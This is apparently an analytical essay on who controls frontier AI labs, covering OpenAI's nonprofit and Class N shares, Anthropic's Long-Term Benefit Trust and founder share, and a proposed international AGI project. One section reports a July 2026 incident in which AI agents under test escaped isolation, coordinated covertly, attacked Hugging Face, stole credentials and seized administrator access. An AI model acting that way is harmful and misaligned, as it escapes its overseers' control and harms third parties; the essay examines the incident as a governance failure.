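
### Investors without votes

When the nonprofit set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' profits, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, with anything above the caps going to the nonprofit. Investors got no say in choosing directors. The nonprofit's board managed the company directly, and the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Microsoft, the largest investor, held a minority share and had little influence over who sat on the board, as Bloomberg Law reported. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved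 for the nonprofit to govern.

According to press reports in 2023, the nonprofit held about 2% of the equity. But its directors had all the votes, regardless of how much money investors had put in.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no details. Fortune (2023) reported that the chair, Greg Brockman, didn't know the meeting was happening. The four also removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company when he heard. Microsoft found out just before the public did.

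Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, pushed for the two men's return. The directors negotiated over the weekend, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman a job. By then, according to Sherwood News, 505 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, is still on it.

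The directors had the only votes, but they lost because they couldn't make several hundred researchers and engineers come to work. Microsoft's offer to Altman gave those employees somewhere to go, and Microsoft already had OpenAI's computing equipment and a licence to its technology. The directors could have stuck to their decision, but they would have been left with a lab that had lost most of its staff.

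The directors' handling of Altman's dismissal weakened the board's position. An account in Fortune blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, while The Economist suggested the directors may have been worried about new products and too little concern for safety. Employees and investors therefore had no agreed reason for the dismissal to weigh against the damage. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2023) called the company's approach to governance a mess, since a board replacing a chief executive should aim for an orderly transition. The board might have held out if it had stated a reason and had a successor who wanted the job. A single case can't settle how much of the defeat came from the staff's leverage and how much from the directors' mistakes.

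Ann Lipton, a business law professor at Tulane University, told Bloomberg Law that the split between a nonprofit and a for-profit might put off big investors after this. OpenAI's lawyers later made a similar claim, telling the California Attorney General in May 2025 that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, although Bloomberg had reported that one of those rounds was oversubscribed.

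### How the nonprofit kept its shares in the vote

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that made grants in health care, education and science. In October 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank made a $22.5 billion payment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

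OpenAI was a charity registered in Delaware and operating in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object to the plan. Delaware had begun its review in October 2024, and former employees and outside lawyers campaigned against the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told California's Attorney General that the nonprofit would stay in control after all and also become a significant shareholder. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to pressure from the two attorneys general, while OpenAI also mentions advice from civic leaders.

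Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the plan, compares the three structures:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Direct management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and can block decisions on safety |
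| Mission comes before profit | Always | Never | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of equity | 26% of equity, plus a warrant for more |

The nonprofit therefore swapped direct management for the power to choose the managers' supervisors, plus a veto in one area.

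### What the Class N shares protect

The Foundation's Class N shares protect its control when OpenAI raises new money, a protection the earlier lab with a $300 million investor lacked. *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI mega-sales* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was then worth $852 billion. The new investors therefore got about 14% of the company. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake would have shrunk to about 22%, but it could still appoint every director.

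OpenAI's managers can't get around the Foundation's control by creating other voters. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or to create another kind of share that votes in elections for directors. The rule on new kinds of shares has an exception for Class B common stock, ordinary shares the company can issue in an acquisition. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to change its corporate governance guidelines.

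The Foundation has these rights only while it holds the Class N shares. It must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before giving up its right of appointment, and the 21 days start only once it has supplied all the material facts. The Attorney General can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The directors owe a legal duty to the mission and to the public, so he could also go to court if he thought they were giving up control for reasons unrelated to the mission. The memorandum has no expiry date, and ending it requires both sides' written consent.

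So the Class N rights could end through a decision by the Foundation's own directors, which makes it important who those directors are.

### Nine people on two boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members. Nine of them also make up the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes to overrule the company's board. Even with Kolter and Christiano in favor, at least four of the nine shared directors would have to vote against a decision of their own company board.

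The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained in September that the nonprofit-only seat was still empty. Christiano's appointment filled it on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, calls this the bare minimum and suspects a public-relations motive. But Christiano would be an odd choice if OpenAI wanted a director who would go along with management. He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

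OpenAI says it overlapped the boards to avoid "fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious people can keep the two roles apart. It also points out that if the directors mostly care about the company, their power to appoint themselves through the Class N shares protects them from big shareholders such as Microsoft more than it protects the mission. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk.

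### Removing a director, removing the chief executive

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but both the Foundation and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, which is three of the nine current directors.

If every ordinary share carries one vote, removing a director required the agreement of holders of about 90% of the shares outside the Foundation when it owned 26%. At 22%, it requires about 86%. The shareholders can't choose the replacements, since the Foundation appoints them. But a director who kept delaying profitable products would know that investors could vote to remove them, and Not For Private Gain predicts that this would weigh on the directors who take the mission most seriously.

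Dismissing Altman has become harder since 2023. Under bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors must vote to remove him, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. The change came to light in documents from Musk's expert witness, the Columbia law professor David Schizer, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The board has eight non-employee directors, so dismissal requires six votes and any three directors can block it. Kolter and Christiano have no vote.

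In principle, the Foundation could get round this rule. Suppose Kolter, Christiano and four of the other directors want to replace the chief executive. They would have only four of the six votes they need on the company's board. But they would be a majority of the Foundation's board, so they could replace two of the company's directors who disagree with two who agree, then hold the vote again. This would take longer than the dismissal in 2023 and give employees and investors more time to organise against it.

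### A veto on safety

The company's directors weigh the mission against shareholders' returns on most questions, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. If delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion in revenue, a director deciding whether the model is safe enough to release has to ignore the $1 billion.

OpenAI hasn't published its definition of a safety question. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's interests and the public's may also conflict. The Safety and Security Committee's powers are set out in a September 2024 document and in a contract between the Foundation and the company. Neither is public, though the Attorney General is entitled to a copy of the contract. According to the public memorandum, the committee oversees how the company develops and releases models and can require changes as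 well as halt a release, and Kolter receives everything the company's directors receive.

In late 2025 the committee's members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Christiano has since joined. Three of the five also sit on the company's board, and all are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the committee had its own staff. The Foundation hadn't appointed a chief executive by then either. The company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee can therefore ask for full-time help if the Foundation's directors support it.

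In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit about the two formal requests for a delay. He said the committee had also often delayed models by asking for more information or data before its final review, and that it had met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee has used its power, because he gave it under oath. It is hard to judge without knowing which models he meant, since a company that accepts a two-week delay to a minor model without complaint may still fight a six-month delay to its flagship.

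### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Drawing on OpenAI's own technical account, Not For Private Gain reported in September that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

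OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack. The agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly.

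The committee's power to halt a release couldn't have prevented the harm, which came from testing models OpenAI hadn't released. The committee also has authority over model development, so it could have demanded better isolation or monitoring, but only if it knew about the warnings. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee. Kolter has a right to see whatever the company's directors see, but he could still miss warnings that staff don't pass on to the directors.

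OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from the inside. A company that cared only about revenue would probably not have paused, but neither step shows whether the nonprofit asked for it or whether the managers would have accepted an order they disliked.

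Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may be considered in safety decisions. It seems fair to raise the question, but bad monitoring doesn't prove that directors put profit first, since staff may have misjudged the danger. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's Attorney General has opened an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The investigators can ask for the internal records that would show whether directors put profit first.

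### Musk's lawsuit and the missing report

Musk, who helped fund OpenAI in its early years, asked a federal court to remove Altman from the leadership and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. His lawyer said he would appeal. The verdict was only about timing, so it doesn't establish that the restructuring was proper. The attorneys general are now the main people who can enforce the nonprofit's rights.

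The trial put evidence on the public record, including Kolter's testimony and the new rule on dismissing the chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Critics took this as a sign that he sees the Foundation mainly as a charity that gives money away, even though the attorneys general deliberately kept the safety committee in the nonprofit.

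The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. A year had passed by 28 October 2026, and no report appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum gives no calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that the report isn't late yet. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover the committee's role in the events before the Hugging Face attack, the resources the committee has received, and how directors deal with conflicts between their two boards. Without a report, outsiders have to rely on court testimony and leaks for most of this.

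### Is 26% a good price?

Taylor (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025) argues that the new structure keeps the mission at the centre and gives the nonprofit money to pursue it before AGI arrives. The Foundation's stake grows with the company, and he announced a first commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI adds that the simpler structure lets it raise the capital its research needs. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously, with help from independent financial advisers. Delaware's Attorney General hired her own adviser before deciding not to object. The Foundation is now the country's biggest charity, according to The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

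In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi presents the argument that the public gave up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars when the nonprofit traded all profits above the caps for 26% of the equity. Whether that is right depends on how likely enormous profits were, and OpenAI hasn't published the caps or the full terms of the warrant that gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant rewards speed and may affect the safety committee's decisions.

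Because of its equity stake, the Foundation bears a large part of any loss, which should make it a careful supervisor of the business. But halting an important model could cost the Foundation billions, and most of its money for curing diseases depends on the company's value.

OpenAI's leaders also have personal conflicts of interest. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares, and says Altman has stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when the contract was signed. The company's rule that most directors must be independent does little to prevent such conflicts, because the board itself decides whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*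 says the directors largely defer to Altman.

Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain reports, told 80,000 Hours that the outcome was better than the December 2024 plan but a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been. His assessment is about right for voting control too. The Foundation has more legal control than a 26% shareholder could expect, but less than the nonprofit had in 2023. The new rules haven't been tested as the old ones were, because no OpenAI board has publicly tried to force a major decision on an unwilling chief executive since the 2023 board tried and failed.

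### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). Altman said in September that the IPO wouldn't happen in 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. The company plans to list in 2027 but hasn't set a date.

Selling ordinary shares wouldn't end the Foundation's right to appoint directors. But bankers or investors could ask the Foundation to accept weaker Class N rights as a condition of the sale, and nine directors who also run the company might see good reasons to agree. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing, and to publish any approval the Foundation gives.

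Each sale of new shares would also reduce the Foundation's percentage and make it a little easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If its stake fell to 15%, holders of about 78% of the other shares could remove directors. A government stake might have a similar effect. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported in June that OpenAI was discussing one with the Trump administration. Not For Private Gain asks whether those shares would be new or come from the Foundation's holding.

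A listing could strengthen oversight by requiring OpenAI to publish its accounts and a detailed description of its risks, and by making its directors easier to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for neglecting its mission. A 2% stake in OpenAI would cost about $17 billion at the March valuation, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A small group that cared about safety could afford that, though it would still have to prove its case.

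Pressure for revenue is already growing. According to press reports collected in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), OpenAI's sales are about 20% below its internal target for the last quarter of 2026, it is on course to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, and it has raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking. In early December, Brockman told employees that a public company would face closer scrutiny of its business figures and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

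## Can a trust with no financial stake hold control at Anthropic?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no financial interest in the company it supervises, and neither do its members. But when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it gave its seven founders a majority of nearly all the other votes. The trust's control of the company now depends largely on who can abolish it.

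### Five trustees and one share

Most trusts hold property for particular people. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware law permits, and its trustees must use the property for a stated goal. That goal, like the company's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The property is Class T stock, which carries the right to elect directors but no economic rights. The trust had 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong by loops (2026).

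Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that corporate law makes directors answer to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. Customers can refuse a bad contract, but other people who might suffer in an AI disaster can't protect themselves that way. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can consider those people's interests, but its directors aren't accountable to them. Anthropic designed the trust to fill that gap. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and leave everyday business alone. For example, they might make sure that managers have reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it.

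Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, both global health charities; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive first, but shareholders can't fill the trust with their own candidates.

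Matheny left the trust in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. (Christiano is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.) Anthropic later announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who is also a director of LawZero. Shah still chairs the trust.

The trustees depend on the company for information. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality. The company must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

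### A majority with an empty seat

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, starting with one director that autumn. The first, Jay Kreps, didn't join until May 2024. The trust became entitled to three of the five seats in November 2024. The board later expanded to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

The trust hasn't always appointed as many directors as it is entitled to. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trustees hadn't replaced him by early October. That left three directors appointed by the trust: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. (Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment doesn't name the trust, and loops infers by elimination that the trust appointed him.) The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief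 executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected.

If the board split three to three, the chief executive had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months the trust was entitled to a board majority but didn't have one. It had caused this itself and could have ended it at any time by filling the seat.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to appoint directors willing to do it. The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence Claude mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

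### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Companies must file a detailed description of themselves with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock, of which only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
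| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F is a single share, and it keeps 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares the company issues. If every Class A shareholder supported a proposal and Founder LLC opposed it, the proposal would fail by 50.1 to 49.9. OpenAI's Class N shares give its Foundation the same protection when the company raises money, but at Anthropic the founders have it too.

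The trust and Founder LLC together can elect every director. If the board keeps its seven seats, the trust fills four and the founders' votes decide the other three. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors so that they would always have direct representation, and Razavi held that seat in October. But under the new rules, outside investors cannot fill any seat without the founders' support.

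Founder LLC belongs to the two Amodeis and their co-founders Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to cast the special share, and a majority decides most questions, so four people can settle most shareholder votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. For example, if six founders remained and split evenly on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes supported, Founder LLC's votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass.

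The founders' 50.1% of the vote doesn't shrink when founders leave. If three remain, two of them could cast it on any question that needs only a majority. The founders' control begins to wind down if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company then waits another 450 days before it takes back their special share without payment. The share could therefore last about a year and a half after the number of founders fell below three.

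After that, the trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to deter hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting.

### Who can end the trust?

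The figure usually given for ending the trust against its trustees' wishes is 85% of shareholders' votes. It comes from Anthropic's 2024 certificate of incorporation, the company's charter, which the website AI Lab Watch obtained from the state of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two routes that applied from November 2025. One needed 85% of all votes, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred stock. The other needed separate approval from 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the earliest investors' preferred stock, and 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock. Either way, at least 75% of the directors also had to agree before the charter could change. On a board of seven that means six, so any two of the trust's four directors could block a change.

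Anthropic has since replaced that certificate. In the version from September 2026, loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The trust had to consent before its shares could be converted into ordinary ones, so loops concluded that any override must be in the separate trust agreement, which wasn't public.

It matters a great deal whether the founders' new Class F share would count in an 85% vote. The 2024 wording excludes only Class T and non-voting preferred stock. If Anthropic kept that wording, Class F would count, because it votes on general matters. The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding after the listing at about 3.2% of Class A, or 1.6% of all general votes, so together they would have about 22% of Class A.

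| | If the founders' share counts | If it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' part of the vote | 61% | 22% |
| Everyone else's part | 39% | 78% |
| Can the others reach 85% without the founders? | No | No |
| Support the founders would need from the others to reach 85% | 61% of the others' votes | 81% of the others' votes |

Under both readings, outside investors can't remove the trust by themselves, and the founders can block its removal if they vote together. Without Class F, any five founders would be enough to block it, since together they hold about 16% of Class A.

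This could change as the founders give away their equity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged 80% of it to charity. If the votes went with the shares, the founders' part of Class A would fall to about 4.5%. They could no longer block an 85% vote unless Class F counted, although outsiders would still need about 89% of the other Class A shares. But donors can sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. Dario Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable accounts called donor-advised funds.

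Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, describes the override differently in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the full filing. He concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the founders may no longer need outside investors' help to remove the trust, which would make the override easier for them to use than the 85% rule. Outside investors would still be unable to remove the trust on their own. The trustees' protection would then depend on the size of the employee majority that the rule requires.

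### Powerless, or safely removable?

The main criticism came from AI Lab Watch, which objected that Anthropic often cited the trust as evidence that it would put safety before profit, yet hadn't published the trust agreement or the size of the majority that could override the trustees. AI Lab Watch suggested that a few big investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to override the trustees. The threat alone could make the trustees defer to investors, even without a vote. When AI Lab Watch later obtained the 2024 certificate, it found nothing bad and called this a small positive update, but kept its other concerns.

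The worry about big technology investors now looks weaker, because Class N stock, which goes mainly to strategic business partners, has no general vote, and the new founder share would outvote any investor. The worry about secrecy has lasted longer. In October 2026, loops noted that a separate voting agreement was also unpublished and might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

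Anthropic replies that the trust is an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right the first time. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but wanted shareholders to be able to act without their consent if the trustees behaved badly or the design failed. The shareholder majority required would rise as the company learned from experience and its technology became more dangerous. Without such a rule, five people who choose their own successors could misuse their power indefinitely.

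Anthropic's investors asked whether what had happened at OpenAI in November 2023 could happen to them. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. That is a good answer for investors, but it worries critics, because a trust that could never act against the wishes of managers and investors would add little to safety.

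### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think Anthropic's design is workable because of the exit. They compare the only three for-profit companies that, by their count, have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, which are Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gioino (2026) sets out their argument in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

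When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to install independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven US states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings, and Unilever lost $20–26 billion of its market value over the next few months, though some of that fall may have had other causes. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territory it controls. It later spun off its ice cream businesses.

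The directors had therefore hurt investors and ended up with the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" and think the same happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. By contrast, Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to back off if investors strongly oppose them, because investors could vote to end the trust.

Three companies, one of them untested, are too few to show that guardians generally fail. The two failures also had different causes. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and eventually got around the subsidiary's directors, while OpenAI's directors lost to their own staff. A rule for removing guardians might have helped Unilever, but OpenAI's staff won without one.

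Fried and Reiter also wrote before the October filing, and described the exit as belonging to investors. But before the listing the seven founders held about 25% of Class A, enough to block an 85% vote, which suggests that the exit didn't belong to investors alone even then. If the new share counts toward that vote, it makes the founders' block much stronger for as long as the share lasts. Fried's mechanism may still restrain the trustees, but they now have most reason to fear offending the founders.

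### What the trustees have done so far

The trust's known formal acts are appointments to the board and to the trust itself. No public record shows the trustees removing a director or opposing a decision by management. They also advise the company's leaders and may have done a great deal in private, but outsiders can't tell whether they agree with management or don't dare to disagree. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. None of the trust's three directors in October had made a career in AI safety, which supports that view, although Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee.

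The trust's legal power has helped a founder. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee, the group that usually proposes new directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

Anthropic still spreads control more widely than most founder-run companies do. Dario Amodei has one vote in seven inside Founder LLC and can't choose most of the directors, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. But since 2023 control has moved towards the founders. They decide nearly every general vote with a share that carries no economic rights, and they can stop anyone else from abolishing the trust. Economic research on dual-class shares gives reasons to worry when people keep control of a company while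 their stake in it shrinks. The founders argue in the filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but the public would have to trust them personally, which the trust was supposed to make less necessary.

The trustees could still force a confrontation by choosing directors who dismissed Dario Amodei. Founder LLC couldn't vote those directors out, because Class F has no say over the trust's seats. The founders would have to overrule the trust, and on Mowshowitz's reading they would need the kind of support that OpenAI's employees gave Altman in 2023. Trustees who expected employees to side with the founders would probably avoid the confrontation, so for now their power is greatest when the founders are divided or the staff support the trust. The trust would be much harder to overrule once fewer than three founders remain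 and the special share is gone.

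## How would votes be shared in a proposed international AI lab?

No group of governments has built a frontier AI lab together, so the voting rules for one are still only proposals. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, contains some of the most specific ones. It proposes a treaty organisation called "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite body that the US dominated in its early years. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and is sure that many of the details are wrong, but it includes percentages and a draft treaty, so readers can work out who would win a vote.

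### Nine founders and four blocks of equity

The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making AI chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, another chipmaker, to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the models. Members would need the project's permission to train large models of their own.

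| Who gets the equity | Share | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| The US | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models | 10% | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% | Only if a country buys it |

Members would pay in proportion to their equity, but nobody would pay for the 10%. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum by selling the other 90% at one share price, the US would pay about $580 billion, the other founders $170 billion and the buyers of the 23% about $260 billion.

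It's unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but countries can be in good standing without joining. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. Half of the reserved equity goes to countries equally and half by population, so even India would fall short, with about 0.9%. New Zealand, a founder, would also fall short, with about 0.2%, if the eight smaller founders split their 15% by the size of their economies.

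Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. The draft treaty has a long list of major decisions that need a two-thirds majority, including which company develops the models, when to release them and what values they should have. The list doesn't include changing the limit on the computing power members may use to train their own models, initially 10^27 operations, or giving permission to exceed it. Read literally, the draft would let the US decide both alone.

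### Could the US pass a two-thirds vote alone?

In the main text of MacAskill's note, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Whether the US could reach two-thirds of the votes alone depends on which shares count. The figures that follow are calculated from MacAskill's percentages and don't appear in the proposal itself.

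If companies buy the whole 23% and the count covers only voting shares, the total falls from 100 to 77, because the companies' shares carry no votes. The US then holds 52 of the 77, or 67.5%, and passes the two-thirds test alone.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of the votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | No |
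| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

The US has two-thirds of the votes once the voting total is 78 points or less. If the reserved shares vote, companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for the total to fall that low, which seems unlikely. If the reserved shares don't vote, 12 points would be enough.

The US could also hold two-thirds of the votes without any company buying a share. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably have no votes, so the US could start with at least 67.5% of the votes and keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought enough shares. The project would choose its main developer during this period. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the US could rewrite the voting rules before most countries had joined.

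MacAskill probably didn't intend this. His summary gives the US 52% of the votes, which is right if all 100 points count whether or not they carry votes. The US would then need 14.7 more points for a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so the US would need all eight, or some of them plus other countries with votes.

The founders' condition would prevent the US from deciding alone, however the votes are counted. Even with two-thirds of the votes, the US would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block a decision. On the Banzhaf index, the US would have about 25% of the power and each of the others about 9%. Without the condition, the US would have all the power if it held 67.5% of the votes. Most of the other founders' protection therefore depends on a condition that the draft treaty does not include.

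### Shutdown switches and divided weights

Votes can't stop a host country from taking full control of the data centres on its territory. MacAskill worries that the US might do this once the project has developed AGI. He would put half of the data centres in the US and the rest in other founding countries, with "kill switches" that the leaders of all the founding members can use.

This could mean that any founder can shut the data centres down alone, or that several must act together. Under the first reading, New Zealand could halt a trillion-dollar project. If all nine founders had to agree, the US could block a shutdown, which would make the switches useless in the case they are meant for.

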